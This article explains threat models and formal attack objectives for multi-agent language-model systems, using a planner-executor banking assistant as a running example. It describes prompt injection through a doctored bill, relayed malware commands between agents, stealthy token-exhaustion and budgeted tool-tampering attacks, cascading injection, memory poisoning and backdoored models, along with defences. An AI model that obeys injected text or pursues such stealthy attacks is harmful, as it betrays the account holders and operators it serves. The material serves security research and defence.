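# Threat models and attack objectives for multi-agent systems of language models

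## What is a multi-agent system, and what does a threat model say about it?

A multi-agent system of language models is a group of AI programs that work on a task together, each running on a large language model and each able to affect what the others do. Developers use these systems to write software and assist research, and in areas where mistakes do more harm, such as finance and medical triage. The programs can act as well as write, so an outsider who gains influence over one of them may be able to move money, read private files or stop the whole group from working. Security researchers describe such a danger in a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker can see and change, and what the defender wants to protect.

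### From language model to agent

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no information between calls and cannot affect anything outside the conversation. An agent is a language model with ordinary software around it. *Position* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model, a profile, a set of tools and, in many systems, a memory.

The profile, or system prompt, is standing text that tells the model which role to play, such as planner, coder or checker. Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs for the model. The model writes the name of a function and the values to give it, and the software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides memory into the conversation in progress, stores that last for one session,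 stores that outlast it, and learned habits of tool use.

These additions make an agent both useful and worth attacking. A tool call changes something in the world, sometimes irreversibly. Chu points out that tool results usually return to the model without any indication of how far to trust them. A false entry in a long-term store can influence an unrelated session weeks later, without anyone noticing the connection.

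### Several agents and the links between them

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines a system as multi-agent when at least two separately addressable participants can affect one another's outputs through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated actions. The number of models does not matter, so two agents running on the same model can form a multi-agent system. A program that asks one model the same question ten times and keeps the most common answer does not qualify.

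A system's topology specifies which agents can send messages to which others. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which have no direct links among themselves. In a complete graph, every agent can write to every other. With five agents in a chain, a false statement from the first reaches the last only after three others have had a chance to rework or drop it, whereas in a complete graph it can reach the last agent directly. In a star, the outer agents depend on the central agent for every message they receive from the rest of the system.

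That central agent is often an orchestrator, which splits a task, hands out the parts and gathers the results. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, study a typical case in which a manager agent works out the next subtask and sends it to a group of agents that share a role. Each agent answers independently, and the manager merges their answers by a fixed rule. The manager then decides whether to run another round or write the final answer.

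Two open protocols now handle many of the connections in these systems. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools. A host application, such as a chat program or a code editor, opens one client for each server, and the servers provide tools, data and ready-made prompts. By design, a server should not have access to the whole conversation or to what happens in other servers. The host keeps the history, asks the user for consent and enforces the security rules, so a carelessly built host removes much of the protection.

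The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol connects agents to each other. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects: an agent card, a public file describing what an agent can do and how to reach it; a task; the messages about that task; and the artifacts it produces. Each agent is opaque to its partners, which can see its card and the progress of the task but not its model, memory, tools or plan. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates how A2A and MCP are used together with the example of a car repair shop, where a mechanic agent would use MCP to read fault codes from a scanner and A2A to ask a supplier's agent whether a part is in stock.

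### A banking assistant

A bank customer's assistant made of two agents can illustrate most of what follows. The planner reads the customer's request and writes a plan in short steps. The executor carries out the steps with tools that can read files, list transactions and schedule payments, then reports back. The planner reads the report and either revises the plan or answers the customer.

Researchers have run versions of this assistant many times, using tasks from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for single agents. Its simulated bank has 11 tools, 16 customer tasks and nine attacker goals. In one task, the customer asks the agent to pay a bill in a text file. One attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the tasks for a planner and an executor, and gave the pair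 four memory arrangements: separate memories, a shared memory, no memory, or a memory for the planner only.

Suppose the customer asks the assistant to pay December's electricity bill. The planner first tells the executor to open the file, and the executor returns the contents. The planner finds the amount and the payee, then tells the executor to make the payment. If someone has added a line to the bill with instructions to pay a different account, the executor returns that line to the planner along with the amount and the due date.

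### The parts of a threat model

Whether that added line is a serious attack depends on whether the attacker could edit the file, whether the attacker knows which tools the executor has, and whether a failed payment counts or only a theft does. The story doesn't include these details. A threat model specifies them before anyone runs a test.

Authors divide the statement up differently. Wang and colleagues use three headings: the attacker's goal, capability and background knowledge. Chu has position, knowledge, goal and persistence, meaning whether the attacker gets one attempt or can keep up a campaign. Yang and colleagues ask for position, capabilities and persistence as well, and add the protected party and the protected property. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning in general by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.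 The lists overlap heavily, and a complete statement for the banking assistant could look like this:

| Part | The doctored bill |
|---|---|
| Position | Outside the system, as a company that sends the customer bills |
| Knowledge | The customer's name and how such assistants generally work; nothing about the models, profiles or messages |
| Capability | Can write any text in the bill; cannot change profiles, tools or messages |
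| Persistence | One bill, one run |
| Trust assumptions | The customer is honest and the bank's tools work as described; neither agent is under the attacker's control |
| Protected party and property | The account holder; no payment leaves the account unless she asked for it |
| Objective | A transfer to the attacker's account |

The row on trust is easy to leave out because it describes everyone except the attacker. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) gives a good example, in which the user is trusted, every outside source of text is untrusted, and the agent is "honest but vulnerable". This means the agent does not set out to work against the user but may mistake outside text for an instruction.

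Small changes to the table change the problem. If the attacker can also rewrite messages between the planner and the executor, filtering incoming bills no longer helps much. If the customer is the attacker, the bank becomes the party to protect, and the customer's request no longer reliably indicates which payments are legitimate. If the assistant keeps its memory between sessions, a bill from December might still affect the rent in March, and a test that ends after one run would miss it.

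Computer security has long grouped the properties to be protected into three broad categories. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means that data and actions stay as their owner intended. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attack on the banking assistant violates confidentiality if it gets the customer's transaction history sent to a stranger, integrity if it redirects a payment, and availability if it traps the two agents in an endless exchange so that the bill never gets paid. Dong and colleagues test one kind of attack goal in each category, which they call privacy leakage, harmful actions and resource exhaustion.

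Chu argues that integrity is the main concern for agents, because most of the harm they do comes from actions the user did not want, and that availability is rarely a target. This is a judgement about 116 published papers, and attackers may have other priorities. The categories also overlap. A fraudulent transfer with the customer's address in the reference line breaches both confidentiality and integrity, so a threat model needs to name the specific property as well as the category.

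### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The doctored bill is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that an agent will read so that the agent follows them instead of its real task. A jailbreak gets a model to do something that its safety training should make it refuse. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but Willison (2024), who coined "prompt injection", objects to this. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection targets an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

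A customer who talks the bank's assistant into explaining how to forge a cheque has jailbroken it. The bill that redirects a payment may not conflict with the model's safety training at all, because the executor's job is to make transfers and another transfer doesn't look dangerous. Better training in refusing harmful requests would therefore help prevent the jailbreak but might do nothing to stop the redirected payment.

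Usage is still unsettled. Debenedetti and colleagues call it direct prompt injection when the user's own input overrides the system prompt, and indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive in outside data. NIST's January 2024 taxonomy classed jailbreaking as direct prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls this a misclassification. Prompt injection and jailbreaking can also occur together. A hidden line in a document may ask for something the model should always refuse, so the attacker has to get the model to follow the line and also get past its refusal.

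Injection works because a language model receives its profile, the user's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of which parts are instructions. According to Chu, the developer's instructions should take priority, followed by those of the operator (the business running the agent), then the user's, and finally text from the environment. But most agents treat text from the environment as though it had authority.

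### Acting on a colleague's message

A single banking agent could also follow the instruction in the doctored bill, but adding a second agent gives that instruction another route to the payment tool. Once the planner has copied the attacker's account number into its plan, the executor receives the number in an ordinary step from the planner, whose steps it is designed to carry out. If only the planner has a memory, the executor has no record that the number came from a bill. He and colleagues observe that most existing frameworks let agents act on incoming messages without any verification. Verifying the sender's identity would not help here, because the message really does come from the planner.

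Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this route with a more harmful payload, a command that installs malicious software. They gave it to 18 models current in July 2025 in three ways. Seventeen models ran the command when it came in the user's prompt, and 15 ran it when it was in hidden text in a document that the agent retrieved. In the third set-up, one agent read the document and asked a second agent, which had command-line access, to run the command. All 18 models complied, including three that had refused the version in the document. The user still received a correct answer to the original question and saw nothing wrong on the screen.

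Each model faced six wordings with up to three runs apiece, and a single success was enough to label it vulnerable, so the figure of 18 out of 18 does not mean that the attack works every time. The comparison also changed more than the sender. The second agent saw the command without the persuasive text around it, and its role was to execute whatever the first agent sent. The experiment therefore shows that the route exists and that a refusal at one point does not close it, but it does not isolate trust between agents as the cause. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that a failure inside a multi-agent system may have nothing to do with there being several agents, and that splitting up the work can reduce risk as well as add to it. For example, an executor that accepted only payees on the customer's saved list would stop the doctored bill even if the planner had been completely misled.

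### What makes a definition formal

A definition is formal when another team could decide from it alone whether a given attack counts. "The attacker steals money" is easy to understand but not formal, because two laboratories could score the same attack differently. They might disagree about whether to count a transfer that the executor scheduled but the bank had not yet sent, or a transfer of one cent.

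In AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues pair every attacker goal with a short program that checks whether the attack has met it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes these checks as deterministic, meaning that the same final state always gets the same verdict. A check might, for instance, inspect the simulated bank after the run to see whether funds have moved. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against having another language model judge the record of the run because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. Dong and colleagues likewise pair each of their attack tasks with a verifier, and He and colleagues include such a function in a general formula for attacks.

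The same run can count as a success or a failure depending on how the attack's objective is worded. Wang and colleagues distinguish an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the system's final answer is wrong in any way, from a targeted one, which succeeds only if the system gives the answer the attacker chose. Suppose the doctored bill confuses the planner, and the executor pays the electricity company twice. The untargeted attack has succeeded because the result is wrong, but the targeted one has failed because the attacker chose a different result.

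## How is an attack on a multi-agent system written as a formula?

The difference between an untargeted and a targeted attack takes two lines of mathematics. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls some of the agents and can send anything in their name, so what the attacker chooses is a set of responses, $R'$. With $y$ for the system's final answer, $y^{*}$ for the correct answer and $y^{\text{tar}}$ for the answer the attacker wants, the two attacks are:

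$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \min_{R'}\ \Pr(y = y^{*})$$

$$\text{targeted:}\quad \max_{R'}\ \Pr(y = y^{\text{tar}})$$

The first attacker makes the correct answer as unlikely as possible, and the second makes the chosen answer as likely as possible. Like most formal definitions of an attack, both formulas contain something the attacker can vary and a number the attacker tries to raise or lower.

These two formulas cover only attacks on the answer. Suppose a doctored bill keeps the planner and the executor writing to each other for an hour, but the electricity company still gets its money. The answer is correct, so this does not count as an attack under either formula. In *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (June 2025), He, Xing and colleagues give a formula meant to cover any objective and any point of attack. They revised the paper in May 2026 under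 the title *Position*.

### The system in symbols

The formula rests on an inventory of the system. The right-hand column below fills it in for the banking assistant.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the banking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| $f_i$ | The language model behind agent $i$ | The model that the planner runs on |
| $T_i$ | The agent's tools | The executor's functions for reading files and scheduling payments |
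| $P_i$ | The agent's profile | The planner's standing instruction to write plans in short steps |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | Communication structure: for each agent, whom it can receive messages from and whom it can send them to | Planner and executor can write to each other |
| $\mathcal{M}$ | The messages themselves | Plan steps and reports |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | Trust management: the rule by which an agent accepts or rejects what it receives | None; the executor carries out every step |
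| $\mathcal{E}$ | The environment | The bank and the customer's files |
| $Mem$ | Shared memory | A store that both agents read, if there is one |
| $Q$ | The initial query | The request to pay December's electricity bill |

The models, tools and profiles together make up the agents, $\mathcal{A}$. Structure, messages and trust make up communication, $\mathcal{C}$. The whole system, and the output it produces from a query, are then:

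$$S_{MA} = (\mathcal{A},\ \mathcal{C},\ \mathcal{E},\ Mem)$$

$$Y_{output} = S_{MA}(Q)$$

When the list contains only one agent, the same expression describes a single-agent system, and the communication part has no effect. Communication is therefore the natural place to look for weaknesses that single agents do not have.

The entry for trust, $\mathcal{T}$, is useful because it distinguishes designs that look the same in a diagram. A diagram of the banking assistant would have an arrow from planner to executor whether the executor obeys every step or first compares it with the customer's request.

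### Choosing the most damaging change

An attack is a search for the best change to one of these parts:

$$\arg\max_{S \in \Theta_S}\ Evaluator(S_{MA}, Q, G)$$

$G$ is the attacker's objective. $S$ is the component under attack, which can be any part of the system or the query itself, and $\Theta_S$ is the set of forms the attacker can give it. The evaluator scores how well the result serves the objective, and "arg max" means that the attacker chooses the form with the highest score.

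For the doctored bill, the component is the environment, because the bill is one of the customer's files. $\Theta_S$ contains every text that could appear in the bill, $G$ is a transfer to the attacker's account, and the evaluator returns 1 if the bank's records contain that transfer and 0 otherwise. An attacker who sits between the two agents has the same $G$ and evaluator, but the component is the messages, and $\Theta_S$ contains every message the planner might plausibly have written.

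He and colleagues leave three things open for each study to fill in: the objective, the component and the search method.

The evaluator depends on the attacker's objective. For harmful code, a tester can run the code. For an attack meant to trigger a particular tool, the evaluator can check whether an agent called it. For wasted resources, it can count tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. For stolen text, it can measure the overlap between the output and the secret. The tool check gives 0 or 1, the overlap measure gives a fraction, and a token count has no fixed upper limit, so scores from studies that use different evaluators cannot be compared directly.

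He and colleagues also suggest some less familiar evaluators for attacks that researchers have yet to develop. One attacker wants to discover how a company has connected its agents. $G$ is then the real communication structure, and the evaluator measures how closely the attacker's guess matches it. The formula fits this case poorly, because $G$ is now a fact about the system and there is no symbol for the guess. Another attacker wants one agent to dominate the rest, so the evaluator could be the correlation between that agent's output and the final answer.

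The choice of component determines where the attacker gets in. For instance, a developer may install a model with a hidden trigger, or someone may rewrite a profile. A tampered tool changes what the executor reports, which changes what the planner does next. The size of $\Theta_S$ matters as much as the choice of component. A supplier who can fill ten pages of a bill has every option available to one who can fill only a payment reference, plus many more, so in theory the first supplier's maximum can never be lower. The maximum found in an experiment can be lower, because the larger set is harder to search.

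The search method depends on what the attacker can see. An attacker with full access to a single model can use GCG, which works out from the model's internal calculations which changes of wording will raise the score. An attacker without that access can have another language model criticise each attempt in words and propose the next, as in TextGrad. Some attackers use a fixed text instead of searching. He and colleagues consider the exact calculation behind GCG computationally infeasible for a whole multi-agent system.

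Wang and colleagues have a related difficulty with their own, narrower formulas. The final answer depends on every round, but their attacker can neither see nor change rounds that have no malicious agent. They therefore have the attacker solve a smaller problem, which is to spoil the subtask answer in each round that does include a malicious agent. The attacker builds a copy of the manager agent, tries out candidate responses on it, and has another model score each attempt and explain why it failed. This is practical, but it solves a different problem, because a manager might notice a bad subtask answer and assign the work again. In that case, even the best attack on the subtask does little to the final answer.

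An experiment can therefore report only the best attack found, which may be well below the maximum in the formula. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that this gap is large for language models. Tests that rely on automatic attacks make models look more robust than they are, because these attacks still do worse than jailbreaks written by people.

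### A worked example

Suppose an attacker can alter one message from the planner to the executor and wants to increase the bank's computing costs. The attacker has two candidate messages. The figures in this example are invented.

| Message to the executor | Tokens used | Compared with a clean run | Bill paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4,000 | 1 | Yes |
| A | 12,000 | 3 times | Yes |
| B | 60,000 | 15 times | No |

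If the evaluator counts tokens, the attacker should send B, which scores 60,000 to A's 12,000. But B leaves the bill unpaid, so the customer complains, somebody at the bank reads the log, and the attack ends. An attacker who hopes to inflate costs for months would rather send A. Adding a condition to the formula that the customer's task must still succeed rules out B and leaves A with the highest score.

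Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, published this condition in general form. Their attacker runs a tool server that a single agent calls, and can change only the text that the server shows to the agent. Writing $\theta$ for that text, $\tau$ for the sequence of tool calls and responses, $C(\tau)$ for the number of tokens the model produces, and $Succ$ for whether the final answer meets the user's goal, the problem is:

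$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[Succ = 1] \ge p_{\min}$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over runs. The attacker looks for the text that gives the highest average cost while still letting the task succeed with at least some minimum probability. Zhou and colleagues have one agent in mind, but the formula doesn't depend on the number of agents. They contrast their attack with earlier ones that push an agent into repetitive loops and often stop it from finishing, which is roughly the difference between A and B.

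The condition can limit the attacker very little. With one of the tested models on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, 96.2% of attacked queries both ran long and ended in a correct answer, while 98.1% ended correctly with an honest server.

Which message is the better attack depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants the assistant out of action on the last day of the tax year will prefer B. The plain formula is the same for this attacker and one who prefers A, although a defence against one might not help against the other. A bank could stop B with a generous limit on tokens per request and never notice A.

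### What the formula leaves out

Some of the problems are only notation. The letter S stands for both the communication structure and the component under attack, so read literally, S appears inside one of its own possible values. The list of attackable components contains a stray $M$, which could mean messages or memory. It also includes the query, although the query is an input to the system, not a part of it. Careful readers can work around these problems, but they might end up with different lists of what the attacker can target.

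The lack of a budget is more serious. $\Theta_S$ could include a limit on how much the attacker changes, but He and colleagues do not put one there. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Attacker*, do set a limit. Their attacker has taken over the tool connections of one agent, watches each call and each result, and can replace a result before the agent reads it. The run ends in an outcome $o$, and $J(o)$ is 1 if that outcome fails the task's own test:

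$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[J(o)] \quad \text{with at most } B \text{ altered tool results}$$

In their experiments, $B$ is 3. The attacker must decide at each step whether to use one of the three now, based on everything the agent has done so far. The formula of He and colleagues describes a single choice, so it would have to be extended somewhat to describe such a plan.

Yan and colleagues introduce the budget to keep the attack from triggering detection systems, but the number of changes is only a rough measure of stealth. One tool result that gives the customer a balance of nine billion pounds will attract more attention than three results that are each off by a few pounds. The formula from He and colleagues includes neither a budget nor any other stealth term.

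The formula also has no average. It refers to one query and one system, as if the same input always produced the same output. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and an attack that works in one run may fail in the next. Suppose message A distracts the executor in only one run out of four, and in the other three the task takes the usual 4,000 tokens. The expected cost is then

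$$0.25 \times 12{,}000 + 0.75 \times 4{,}000 = 6{,}000 \text{ tokens,}$$

which is 1.5 times the clean cost. A team that reported its best run would claim a factor of 3. Queries vary too. A message tuned to the electricity bill may do nothing when the customer asks for her balance. Wang and colleagues deal with randomness by maximising a probability, and Zhou and colleagues take their average over queries as well.

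Memory is in the definition of the system, but He and colleagues leave it out when they go through the components one by one, saying its design is "flexible and highly agent-specific". The same is true of tools and profiles, which they do analyse. The formula is also limited in how it can represent memory, because it has room for only one query and the December bill that affects the rent in March involves two.

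The evaluator also takes only the system, the query and the objective as inputs, with no explicit record of what happened during the run. If researchers treat it as a test of the final output, they will miss attacks like the one in which Lupinacci and colleagues got an agent to run malicious software while the user received a correct answer. Another gap is that "arg max" returns a "best" attack even if every possible change to the bill scores zero, so a separate threshold is needed to tell whether the attack achieved anything.

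### A repaired version

The restatement below fills these gaps with parts of the other definitions. He et al. did not publish it in this form.

$$\delta^{*} \in \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{q,\omega}\big[V(\tau_{\delta}(q,\omega),\, g)\big]$$

subject to

$$k(\delta) \le B, \qquad \Pr[D(\tau_{\delta}) = 1] \le \alpha, \qquad \Pr[U(\tau_{\delta}) = 1] \ge p$$

Here $\delta$ is everything the attacker does. It can affect several components at once, including memory, and can be a fixed text or a rule for reacting during the run. The set $\Delta$ contains every $\delta$ that the attacker's position, knowledge and powers allow. The input $q$ is a request, or a series of requests with memory carried over between them, drawn from those that customers actually make, and $\omega$ is the randomness of the models and tools. The evaluator $V$ scores the record of the run, $\tau_\delta$,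 against the objective $g$. This record includes messages, tool calls and stored memories as well as the answer.

The three conditions cover the budget, stealth and the user's task. The attack may use at most $B$, measured by $k$ in edits, money or whatever the study specifies. A specified detector, $D$, must raise an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. The user's task, $U$, must succeed with probability at least $p$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the stealth condition for an attacker who doesn't mind getting caught, and setting $p = 0$ removes the task condition for one who doesn't care about the task. In the single-run version of the banking example, $p = 0$ selects message B and $p = 0.9$ selects message A.

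An attack then succeeds if its average score reaches a threshold that the study set beforehand. When $V$ can only be 0 or 1, the average score is the probability of success, and the attack success rate that most experiments report is an estimate of that probability.

A study that uses this version has to specify more. It must name the detector that defines "stealthy," because an attack that a keyword filter misses may be obvious to an accountant. It must also say which customers and requests it averages over, because a different mix will produce a different number. In their small experiment, He and colleagues report the share of ordinary tasks completed next to the attack success rate, even though their formula has no term for that share.

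### Edges, tampered parts and stealth

An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIARENA*, take a more compact approach. ACIArena is a benchmark for agent cascading injection, an attack in which one compromised agent passes malicious instructions on to others that trust it. Each agent consists of a decision rule $\pi$, which is the language model at work, a profile $\mathcal{P}$, a memory $\mathcal{M}$ and tools $\mathcal{T}$. It receives an instruction $\mathcal{I}$ from the user or another agent and produces a message:

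$$m = \pi(\mathcal{I}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{T})$$

The system is a set of such agents and a set of directed edges. An edge from one agent to another means that the first can send messages to the second. The banking assistant has two edges, one in each direction. Agents take turns in a fixed order, and the final response comes either from one designated agent or from merging several messages.

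A small triangle marks any part that an attacker may have tampered with. An attack through the input could affect the instruction, the memory or the tool descriptions:

$$m_{\text{malicious}} = \pi(\mathcal{I}^{\triangle}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{M}^{\triangle}, \mathcal{T}^{\triangle})$$

For a malicious agent, An and colleagues put the triangle on the profile instead. For a message altered on the way, they wrap the agent's output in a function called "attacker". They also put a triangle on $\pi$, which is odd because an attacker who rewrites messages in transit doesn't need to change the model that wrote them.

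This notation handles memory better than He and colleagues' does, since it gives each agent its own memory and counts that memory as a target. It also makes the route of an attack easy to follow, because a tampered message from one agent becomes the instruction for the next. However, it has no symbol for the environment or for trust. The difference between an executor that checks its instructions and one that doesn't would appear only within $\pi$ or the profile.

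An and colleagues use a separate formula to develop their attacks. They start from a hand-written objective, $a_0$, and produce variants of the attack text. They run each variant, $a'$, on $N$ different multi-agent systems, keep the one with the highest score and repeat until they reach a set number of rounds. A language model does the scoring:

$$J(a') = s(a', c) + \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_N}{N}$$

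The stealth score, $s$, measures how closely the attack resembles the harmless text normally found at that entry point, $c$. For example, an attack hidden in a profile scores higher if it reads like an ordinary profile. The harm score, $h_j$, measures how well system $j$'s response matches the original objective, $a_0$.

Adding the stealth and harm scores lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. The judge uses five-point scales, so an attack with 5 for stealth and 1 for harm gets the same total, 6, as one with 2 for stealth and 4 for harm. The first attack is perfectly disguised but achieves nothing. A condition like the one on detection in the repaired formula avoids this by excluding attacks that aren't stealthy enough and ranking the rest by harm alone. The sum is still useful early in a search, when there may be no variant that meets a strict condition but the variants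 still have to be ranked.

The average here is taken over systems, so an attack scores higher if it works on many designs. A high score could still depend on a particular task, because the average is not taken over queries. An and colleagues judge whether the finished attacks succeed by checking for a specific string in the final response or asking a language model for a yes or no, rather than by using $J$.

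An earlier definition of the same attack counts victims. Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, write $C(\epsilon, a_c)$ for the set of agents that end up compromised when the attacker plants exploit $\epsilon$ in agent $a_c$. The attacker picks both, to make the set as large as possible:

$$\max_{a_c,\,\epsilon}\ |C(\epsilon, a_c)|$$

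They call the size of the set the blast radius, and an attack must reach at least one agent beyond the first to count. In their simple model of how an attack spreads, a compromised agent $i$ compromises agent $j$, which trusts it, with probability $p_{i,j}$. The model treats these chances as independent, so an agent that trusts two compromised agents, each with a 50% chance of passing the attack on, is compromised with probability $1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. But if both forward the same text, an agent that rejects it once will probably reject it again, and the true probability will be closer to 50%.

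The number of compromised agents can also be a poor measure of the damage. An attack that takes over only the executor and empties the account has a blast radius of 1, so it does not count as successful under this definition, while one that gets both agents to append an advertisement to their messages has a blast radius of 2.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes each vulnerable moment as a "threat snapshot" and chains snapshots together instead of writing one formula for the whole system. In its example, a research agent with few permissions reads the web and a trading agent can place orders. In one snapshot, a web page leads the research agent to write a malicious report, and in the next, the report leads the trading agent to buy. Testing each step separately takes much less work than searching over the whole system. But the results can be combined,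 for instance by multiplying the two success rates, only if the report that works in the second snapshot is one that the research agent can be led to write in the first.

### Should security start from formulas or from engineering?

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that developers should design agents around rules that have guided computer security for decades, many of which go back to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. One rule, least privilege, gives each part of a system only the access its task requires. Another, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access, not just the first. Defence in depth, a later addition, means using several safeguards so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

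He and colleagues present this as the main alternative to their own view. They describe it as a bottom-up approach that starts from faults observed in real systems and adapts known safeguards to fix them. They call their own approach top-down because it starts from general threat models and works towards particular systems. They accept that practical safeguards matter, but argue that a general model can reveal structural weaknesses that might not show up in isolated cases.

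The banking assistant example partly supports both sides. A designer could think of restricting the executor to saved payees without writing an optimisation problem. But that rule doesn't stop messages A and B, which don't change the payee. A designer who had gone through the possible evaluators one by one would have considered token costs before the first inflated invoice arrived.

The two camps are closer than He and colleagues suggest. Zhang and colleagues also state a threat model, in which the user is honest and the attacker controls outside agents or tools, and they measure results. Their proposed design, AgentSandbox, keeps the user's personal data with one long-lived agent and gives each task to a temporary agent that receives only the data it needs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it cut the attack success rate from 49.3% to 5.6%. The share of tasks completed stayed at 87.5% when nobody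 attacked, and fell from 78.5% to 67.4% under attack. Over all four of AgentDojo's task areas, the average attack success rate fell from 44% to 4%. (Their text gives 58.84% for the undefended agent, but that is the average of the neighbouring column, utility under attack.)

All these figures come from one style of injected message, so they give the score for only one of the attacker's options, while the formula takes the maximum over all of them. An attacker who knew about the sandbox could look for a message that works better against it. The best argument for having the formula, even for someone who only builds safeguards, is that it separates the score of a tested attack from the maximum.

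Applying an engineering principle also requires precise definitions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) considers least privilege necessary against prompt injection but describes two obstacles. A language model can carry out almost any task, so there is no fixed list of the privileges it needs. There is also no developer to write the access policy, only a user who may know nothing about security. Someone must still decide which tools and payees "pay December's electricity bill" allows, and an evaluator has to answer nearly the same question.

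Combining safeguards raises a similar problem. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same three principles but warns that one safeguard can weaken another. An and colleagues found that one defence against hijacked instructions made data theft more likely to succeed. A team that tested the defence only against hijacking would have counted it as an improvement.

A formula for an attack can look more precise than it is. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than older problems in adversarial machine learning, which involved simple models with well-defined objectives. Writing "Evaluator" in a formula does not remove that difficulty. For a bank transfer, the evaluator can be a few lines of code that look up an account. For harmful advice, it is usually another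 language model, and a team that maximises the score may end up with text that scores highly but would harm nobody.

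## What is the attacker assumed to know and control?

Four attackers could try to redirect the payment for December's electricity. A company could add a line to its bill, a stranger with the customer's password could type a request into the assistant, a software firm could sell the bank a dishonest executor, and an engineer who runs the bank's servers could edit the messages between the two agents. They share an objective, but each can make different changes, so the highest score the attack formula allows also differs. An experiment measures how well a system resists one kind of attacker, and the result can change greatly if the attacker gains access or information.

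### Where the attacker starts

Yang and colleagues distinguish four adversary positions, which match the four people above. An external adversary controls content or services outside the system. A user-level adversary has the same interface as any other user. A member adversary controls one or more of the agents. An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the message router, the stored memory or the software that monitors for attacks.

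A threat model has to list the attacker's powers separately, because the attacker's position doesn't determine them. One server engineer may only be able to read messages, while another can also rewrite them, add an agent or change which agent may use a payment tool.

Chu has only three positions: outside the system, inside it with limited but legitimate access, and in the supply chain. A supply-chain attacker tampers with a model, tool or framework before anyone installs it. This attacker is hard to place among the four positions, because a firm that sells a model with a hidden trigger may have no contact with the system once it is running. Chu's three positions don't clearly cover a malicious fellow agent, although a separate table of actors includes one.

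An attacker can also gain a better position during the attack, as the company with the doctored bill does when the planner passes the company's instruction to the executor. Some experiments start at that stage, with an agent that is already malicious, so their success rates don't account for attacks that would fail before reaching it.

### What the attacker knows

In the definitions of He and colleagues, a black-box attacker acts like a regular user and knows nothing about the system's set-up or models, while a white-box attacker has access to everything. The grey-box category covers the cases in between, and He and colleagues give two examples. One attacker guesses the communication structure from what the system does, since a simulated software company will probably have a manager and an engineer. Another knows which model a particular agent runs on and can read what that agent receives,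 but knows nothing about the rest of the system.

Chu defines grey-box more narrowly, as knowing the architecture but not the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). An eavesdropper who reads one agent's messages without knowing how the system is built would be grey-box, or close to it, under the second example from He and colleagues, but has no clear place in Chu's scheme. Listing what the attacker knows is more useful than choosing a label.

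Experiments can also give the attacker knowledge that the threat model doesn't mention. Dong and colleagues wrote a separate linking text for each model family to make their injections fit the surrounding message, so their attacker in effect knows whether the system runs on GPT or Gemini. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) revised attack texts that failed in early rounds so they were more likely to get past the target agent's instructions. To do the same, a real attacker would need a copy of the system to practise on, or many unnoticed attempts.

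### How long the attack lasts

Chu considers whether the attacker gets one attempt or a whole campaign, and also sorts attacks into four classes by the delay between planting the text and the harm. The harm can come at once, later in the same session, or in a later session through stored memory. In the fourth class, the delay is not bounded by sessions, either because the behaviour drifts gradually or because the trigger is hidden in the model's weights.

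One of these two kinds of persistence can occur without the other, as with the single December bill that affects the rent in March. Saving the false account number in December and reading it in March both look normal, and neither session's log contains the whole attack. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests the third or fourth class, but there is evidence that planting the text can be easy. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that inserts false memories using only ordinary queries and succeeds in 98.2% of insertions.

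### Five sets of assumptions

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who intercepts messages. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with six types of attack on systems of four agents. These two studies and the other three in the table all measure harm within a single task or attempt.

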